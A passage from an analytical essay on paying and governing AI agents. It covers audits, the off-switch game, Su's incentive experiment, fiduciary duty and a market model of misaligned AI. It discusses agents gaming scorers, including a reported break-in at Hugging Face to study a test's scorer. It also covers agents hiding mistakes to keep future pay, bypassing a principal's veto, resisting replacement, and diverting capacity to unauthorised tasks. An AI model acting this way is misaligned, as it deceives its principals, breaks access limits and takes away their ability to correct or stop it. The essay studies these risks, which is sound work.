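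Weaker optimisation means stopping training early, paying less per point, or favouring higher-scoring actions without always choosing the top one, as in the soft maximisation of human power. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied how a "gold" score for answer quality changes as a model optimises harder against a proxy. This makes weaker optimisation the most carefully tested of the five, though the tests measured the quality of text, not effects on people's lives. Weaker optimisation also gives up real improvements. An agent that stops after moving one unit from (2, 8) leaves the woman at 3.04, when it could have brought her to 3.22.

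A cap avoids this loss if the designer knows where to set it. If the agent is paid for health only up to 5 units, it has full incentives until (5, 5) and none afterwards, but with a cap of 8 it can undo all the good it has done. The right cap also differs from person to person, and an agent that has reached its cap has no reason to help further, as in ACCESS.

Audits need to measure something that the agent's payoff doesn't include. Suppose the assistant can add 2 false points to a monthly score and earn an extra $20, and an auditor has a 1 in 10 chance of catching it. If the provider forfeits the $20 when caught, its expected gain is still $18, so the fine has to exceed $180. That is more than the provider can earn from the client in three months of perfect scores, so the payer will need a bond or money in escrow to cover it. Auditors should also check vulnerable clients more often, since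 an agent may mislead only them. And if a developer uses the audit results in training, the model may learn to satisfy the auditors instead, and later audits will reveal less.

Revision by the principal is the only one of the five remedies that can add something nobody thought of at the start. OpenAI revised its reward after a few days, but it had feedback from a service with 500 million weekly users, while the woman has one assistant and no earlier version to compare it with. She could review the proxy every three months with someone the provider doesn't pay, and ask what has become worse as well as what has improved. Van Roy suggests that a system should keep learning what its user wants and ask before it does anything risky. The assistant could ask the woman whether she would give up dancing to lower her risk of a fall, and change the proxy if she says no.

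## Whether payoffs govern AI agents, and what else is needed

Revising the proxy helps only if the payoff influences what the assistant does. A human employee who wants a bonus has a reason to do the work that earns it, but it is less clear why money, a budget or a training score would motivate an AI system in the same way.

### Kolt's doubt

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) argues that AI agents raise the same problems as human ones. Both know things their principals don't and have discretion, and both may be disloyal or pass work on to other agents. The usual remedies in law and economics are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt thinks all three might fail when an agent works at superhuman speed and scale and nobody can interpret its decisions.

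Suppose a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt points out that this instruction leaves many questions open, including which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, whether it may delegate, and who is liable for harm. Promising the agent a share of the million would not answer them. An agent that makes thousands of sales in an afternoon could also do harm before anyone reviews the first sale. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure that would make agents' activities more visible and establish who is liable for them.

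The payoff can influence an AI agent indirectly, even if it doesn't motivate the software, because the provider is a company that responds to money and decides how to train and run the agent. One woman's fee of $10 a point won't change how the provider trains a model with millions of users, but it might change how much computing time the provider spends on her account.

Another reply to Kolt is that some incentives are easier to apply to software than to people. A developer can put an assistant through 10,000 simulated drug interactions and reward it for every one it catches, which no employer could do with a nurse. This reply holds only when situations resemble the training and someone can check the results.

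### Why a rewarded system may not seek reward

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the system knows its score or cares about it, so a training reward doesn't work like a wage. The AI researcher Alex Turner made this argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Many goals can lead an agent to the same reward. Suppose that in training, clients always thank the assistant when it looks after them well. An assistant that cares about their health, one that seeks thanks, and one that seeks the reward itself could all get perfect scores. They would behave differently only when a client needed to hear something unwelcome.

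Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right. It still played well, but it had learned the wrong goal.

Training an agent with a payoff that satisfies the improvement-only condition therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will want to improve anyone's life. But designers can't assume that agents will ignore their scores either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked.

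### An experiment with promises and resources

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested whether models respond to incentives while they work. Su defines an incentive as something that the principal can set and the agent can observe before acting, that depends on verified results, and that changes what the agent can do or what it gains. A promise of a bonus in a prompt doesn't qualify, because the agent won't actually receive anything.

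The experiment used 60 tasks with answers that a program could check, 15 each of scheduling meetings, adding up data from tables, answering questions from several documents, and planning jobs that depend on one another. Su ran every task under four conditions, for 240 runs, pairing a neutral or persuasive prompt with resources that were either fixed or allocated by a policy. The persuasive prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. With fixed resources, a small DeepSeek model got one attempt and a thinking budget of 1,200 tokens. The policy sent the more valuable tasks to a larger Kimi model with 3,000 tokens. It also gave every task an outside check and a second attempt if the first failed.

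| Prompt | Resources | Tasks solved | Cost per task, in relative units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Fixed | 90.0% | 0.82 |
| Persuasive | Fixed | 86.7% | 0.88 |
| Neutral | Allocated by policy | 100% | 3.96 |
| Persuasive | Allocated by policy | 100% | 3.71 |

The persuasive prompt had no detectable effect. With fixed resources, the model solved 52 tasks instead of 54, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 62% of the time (p = 0.62). The allocation policy raised the success rate on the scheduling tasks, the hardest ones, from 60% to 100%. The paper's abstract gives p = 0.008 for this increase, but the detailed results give that figure for the overall gain under the persuasive prompt.

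The policy cost 4.8 times as much per task as the small model. It would have cost less per correct answer only if the small model had solved fewer than 21% of tasks (1 in 4.8), but the small model solved 60% of even the hardest ones. Paying that much for reliability could make sense for prescriptions, but probably not for a grocery list.

The result for prompts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models solved nearly everything outside the 15 scheduling tasks. Only on those tasks could a promise have improved performance much, so Su could easily have missed a modest effect.

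The result for resources doesn't show that the model was seeking pay. The valuable tasks went to a stronger model with more time, and any failed task got a second attempt. Those advantages would improve results whatever the model was paid. The policy also allocated the larger budget by the value of the task, not past performance, so the model hadn't earned it. By Su's own definition, that makes this a poor test of an incentive.

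Only the paper's simulation includes an agent that earns bonuses, budgets and authority through good work. Over 3,000 simulated tasks, the full scheme raised the value produced per unit of cost from 7.09 to 16.67 and cut the share of claimed successes that were false from 33.3% to 11.5%. But Su programmed the simulated agent to choose its effort according to its payoff, so the simulation doesn't test whether real models do this. Even in the simulation, most of the gain came from matching resources to tasks, without which value per unit of cost fell by 79%. Removing the agent's stake in future work changed value per unit of cost by only 0.1%, and changing the size of the bonus had no clear effect. A bonus that the agent could collect just by claiming success didn't improve its work.

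Neither part of the paper involved a person whose welfare could change, and nobody paid a model. We still don't know whether an assistant would look after the woman better if raising her score earned it a larger budget.

### Why future pay makes dismissal costly

Su also gives a theoretical reason for long relationships. Suppose a provider earns $6 a month after costs if it works carefully. If it skimps, it earns $10 this month, and then the client dismisses it. If it values next month's money at 90% of this month's, and so on, careful work is worth

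6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9² + … = 6/(1 − 0.9) = $60

Skimping is worth only $10, so the provider works carefully. It would do so as long as it valued next month's money at least 40% as much as this month's. The calculation assumes that skimping always leads to dismissal, but the client can't see the provider's effort, so the real protection is weaker.

Of the $60, $54 comes from future months, and the provider loses it if the client dismisses the assistant for any reason. Suppose the assistant forgets to renew her home insurance, and she would dismiss it if she found out. Hiding the mistake preserves the $54. The provider also has a reason to make leaving difficult if she would rather manage alone. Bonds and deferred pay strengthen these incentives if she can take the money by ending the contract, so when she leaves, it is better to pay the provider whatever it has already earned.

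Su acknowledges that any arrangement that makes an agent's continued operation valuable also makes ending it a loss. In Su's design, the principal can reset the agent's record without negotiating with it, and a new agent starts with little authority. It may read files at first, then write drafts, send messages and run programs as its record improves. It always needs the principal's approval to spend money or sign documents. These rules limit what an untested agent can do to protect itself. But the agent that has earned the most authority also has the most to lose from a reset.

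### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a reason to accept being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that wants to maximise a person's utility but isn't sure what she wants. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the assistant is considering booking the woman two weeks at her sister's house. The trip is equally likely to be worth 4 or −3 to her. She knows which, but the assistant doesn't. Its expected payoffs are

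- acting at once: ½ × 4 + ½ × (−3) = 0.5
- waiting for her decision: ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2
- switching itself off: 0

Waiting is best because she allows the trip if it would be good and stops it if it would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

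The proof assumes that the agent's payoff is exactly the person's utility, that she knows how good the action would be for her and decides accordingly, and that asking her does not itself reduce that payoff. It also assumes that the agent has no other way to learn what she wants and that the game is played only once. The table shows what happens to the trip when some of these assumptions fail.

| Situation | Acting at once | Waiting | The agent's choice |
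|---|---|---|---|
| She always decides correctly | 0.5 | 2 | Wait |
| She decides wrongly 20% of the time | 0.5 | 1.3 | Wait |
| She decides at random | 0.5 | 0.25 | Act |
| The agent is 90% sure the trip is good, and she decides wrongly 10% of the time | 3.3 | 3.21 | Act |
| She always decides correctly, but stopping the trip means dismissing the assistant, which then loses $54 of future pay | 0.5 | −0.7 | Act |

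When the two values are equally likely, the agent waits if she is wrong less than 43% of the time. If it is 90% sure that the trip is good, it waits only if she is wrong less than 8% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. An assistant may wrongly treat a 78-year-old like the toddler. An agent that is overconfident about what she wants, or that underestimates her judgement, will ignore her when she most needs to stop it.

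If the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] measures how strongly that probability rises with the action's value to her. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules what the agent would have done. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, which grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

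Designers can't just make the agent as uncertain as possible. An assistant with no idea what the woman wants would have to ask about everything and couldn't tell which proposals were worth making. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches what it knows. Extra uncertainty does more damage when the agent has more actions to choose from. An agent that can learn from other sources might also disable the switch, read the woman's old letters, and then decide for itself.

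The last row of the table shows how pay can remove the assistant's incentive to defer. At $10 a point, $54 is 5.4 points, and the assistant bypasses her to avoid any loss above 3 points. The principal should therefore be able to refuse a single action without ending the contract. A commission has the same effect. If a travel company paid the assistant's provider more than $30 for the trip, the assistant would book it without asking. A real language model may not calculate any of this, but the game shows what an incentive to defer depends on.

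### The provider as a third party

The off-switch game has only two players, the person and the agent. A real assistant also has a provider, which can limit how much computing the assistant uses, as happened with Claude Code.

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study providers that secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. They cite research by Cai and others, who found such a switch hard to detect from the answers alone. Outcome-based pricing can remove the incentive to switch, but checking the outcome may cost more than the customer gains.

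In one of their examples, good work costs the provider $1 and is worth $2 to the customer, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The customer can tell them apart only by paying $1 for a check. To get good work, she has to pay for the check and also pay the provider $1, which leaves her with no net gain. If she could trust the provider, she could skip the check and be $1 better off.

As in the earlier experiment with three OpenAI models, the customer saves money under their contracts by paying for a thorough check only when a cheap signal makes it worthwhile. Random checks could save even more, but only if the provider believes she will carry them out. Suppose she promises to check 1% of the work and pay $100 each time it passes. The provider would still earn an average of $1 for good work, the expected cost of checking would fall to one cent, and she would keep 99 cents. But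 once the work is done, she saves $101 by not checking, so the provider has little reason to believe her promise. Saig and colleagues therefore also study contracts in which the customer can't commit to a rate of checking, and others in which she never pays more for work she checks than for work she doesn't. For the woman's assistant, an independent auditor could choose which months to check, so that neither side could avoid a check to save money.

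### Loyalty and secret profit

Contracts of this kind change how much the provider gains from each choice. The law of agency also forbids some choices, however profitable they are. Legally, an agent is a fiduciary, someone who must act loyally for another person. In English law, a fiduciary may not profit from its role or enter a situation where its interests conflict with its duty, unless the principal gives informed consent.

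These rules are deliberately strict. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a market lease for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court still made him hold it for the child, because trustees who could keep such leases would have little reason to try hard to renew them for their beneficiaries. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), an agent helped investors buy a hotel in Monte Carlo while taking €10 million from the seller without properly telling them. The UK Supreme Court held that the money belonged to the investors.

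This is stricter than the improvement-only condition, which allowed the provider to take a commission from the grocery shop. A fiduciary couldn't keep that commission without the woman's informed consent. She could also claim the $300 the shop paid the provider in the hearing-aid deal, without proving that she overpaid.

It is unsettled whether a company that sells an AI assistant owes its users such duties, but a contract can impose them. They would bind the provider, because software can't own money or appear in court. But a provider may get consent through terms of service that few users read. And if she can recover only the $300, a provider that expects to escape detection most of the time still profits.

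### Liability, fines and prohibitions

Liability makes the provider pay for the harm it causes, so it works like a payoff and has some of the same faults. A provider will skip worthwhile safety checks if it expects to pay low damages, like Hanson's insurer when the life policy is too small. Courts often base much of an award for a death on lost earnings, so a provider has less financial reason to protect a retired person than someone still working. It may also be hard to prove that the assistant caused the harm.

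A penalty can also change how people think about the rule. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, but once there was a fine, they felt they were paying for a service.

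The fine was tiny, about 10 shekels when a month's care cost 1,400, and a large one would presumably have worked. The study also concerns people, who can feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, so it applies better to a provider's managers than to its software. A learning system that earns 8 points for a lie and loses 5 as a penalty still gains 3 by lying, whether or not it has a sense of obligation that the penalty could weaken.

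Making the worst actions impossible seems safer than penalizing them. A designer who fears that the assistant might change the woman's will can deny it access to her lawyer's system. Su similarly argues that a permission must be a check built into the agent's tools, because an instruction in the prompt doesn't block any action. Such a barrier works even if training gave the agent the wrong goal, and nobody has to estimate how bad the harm would be.

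Prohibitions also have drawbacks. A ban on payments above $1,000 without the woman's confirmation would stop most frauds, but it would also stop the assistant from paying for an emergency repair while she is in hospital. Designers can't list every harmful action in advance, and a capable agent may find a way around a barrier, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Fixed bans therefore work best for a few actions that are serious, easy to define and rarely in her interest, and the payoff still has to guide the assistant's ordinary choices.

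### An agent that copies its principal

Duties and bans restrain an agent whose interests differ from its principal's. Gwern proposes removing that difference instead by training a model to emulate one person's personality, values and preferences. He claims this "weakly solves" the principal-agent problem because the agent would share the principal's goals.

The model would keep training on her messages and corrections, so each correction would change it permanently instead of being lost when the conversation ends. Several versions of the model would run side by side, and the system would ask her when they disagreed. Gwern expects it to ask many questions at first, and later only a few hard ones a day. He counts the time she spends on the system against it, unlike a company that profits from engagement. He also expects such an agent to resist attacks better than a general chatbot, because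 it would treat an email telling it to send her passwords to a stranger as absurd, just as she would.

An agent that imitates a person also copies her weaknesses. If the woman believes the man who pretends to be her grandson, an accurate copy of her may believe him too. Gwern wants the agent to produce what she would produce, but better, which requires a standard of what is better, and any such standard is another proxy. Her own judgement would be the natural standard, but it would have led her to send the $5,000.

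Having the same preferences as someone also doesn't guarantee wanting what is good for her. Identical twins who both love cake may fight over the last slice. If a model copies the woman's wish to go on living, it might apply that wish to itself and resist being replaced. Training would have to teach the model that her preferences are about her, not about itself.

The off-switch game suggests that as the copy improves, it becomes more certain of what she wants and has less reason to let her overrule it. This can do harm when the copy is confident but wrong, which can happen because people change their minds, sometimes for reasons their old messages would not predict. Gwern relies on frequent checks with the principal, and thinks drift in the model's values only needs to stay small over one lifetime.

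The provider would also still have its own interests. Gwern thinks the system should cost more than $1,000 a month at 2026 prices, and would sell it through a public benefit company whose founders keep voting control. A provider that earns over $12,000 a year from a client has more to lose if she catches it cheating, but it would still make an extra $300 from the hearing-aid deal if she didn't. The provider would also hold more revealing data about her than anyone has ever collected. Gwern proposes encrypted connections to tamper-proof servers to keep that data from outsiders.

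There is no evidence yet that this works. Gwern rates the proposal only as "possible" and is exploring a prototype trained on his own writing. He complains that current chatbots imitate him badly even though he has published millions of words. The woman may have written very little, but he expects well-chosen questions to make up for that.

### Whether markets discipline misaligned AI

If better agents earn more for the companies that use them, competition might solve some of these problems without new rules. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines this with a model of the whole economy. Each firm owns some computing capacity, which an AI agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent maximises

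m × profit from useful work + score from the unauthorised task

where m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for the risk of a disaster that hits all of them. The owner knows what the agent is maximising but can't control how it uses the capacity.

Prices limit how much capacity agents divert. When agents across the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI both raise the profit from each additional unit of useful AI work, which gives every agent a reason to divert less.

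The shared risk works against this, because more diversion makes a disaster more likely, which lowers m but not the agent's score from the unauthorised task. Useful work then becomes less attractive by comparison. With one set of illustrative numbers, including a disaster that destroys 99% of output, the economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%. A third solution, at 35%, is unstable. If every agent expects the others to behave well, most capacity goes to useful work, but if they expect widespread diversion, most capacity can end up diverted.

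Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible numbers. Their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because it relies on AI systems to estimate how misaligned AI systems are, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

The discipline in this model depends on the agent caring about profit and on diversion reducing it. These conditions don't help the woman much, because neglecting her may raise her provider's profit, and no market price rises when her life gets worse. Competition between providers protects her only as far as she can tell good providers from bad ones.

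That makes checking valuable, but Pinter finds that spending more on it doesn't always help. When every firm checks its agents more, the agents do more useful work, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the incentive to divert. Shifting a little spending from computing capacity to checking can make people better off, but firms would have to do it together. A firm deciding alone has too little reason to shift, because it ignores how its own agents add to the shared risk.
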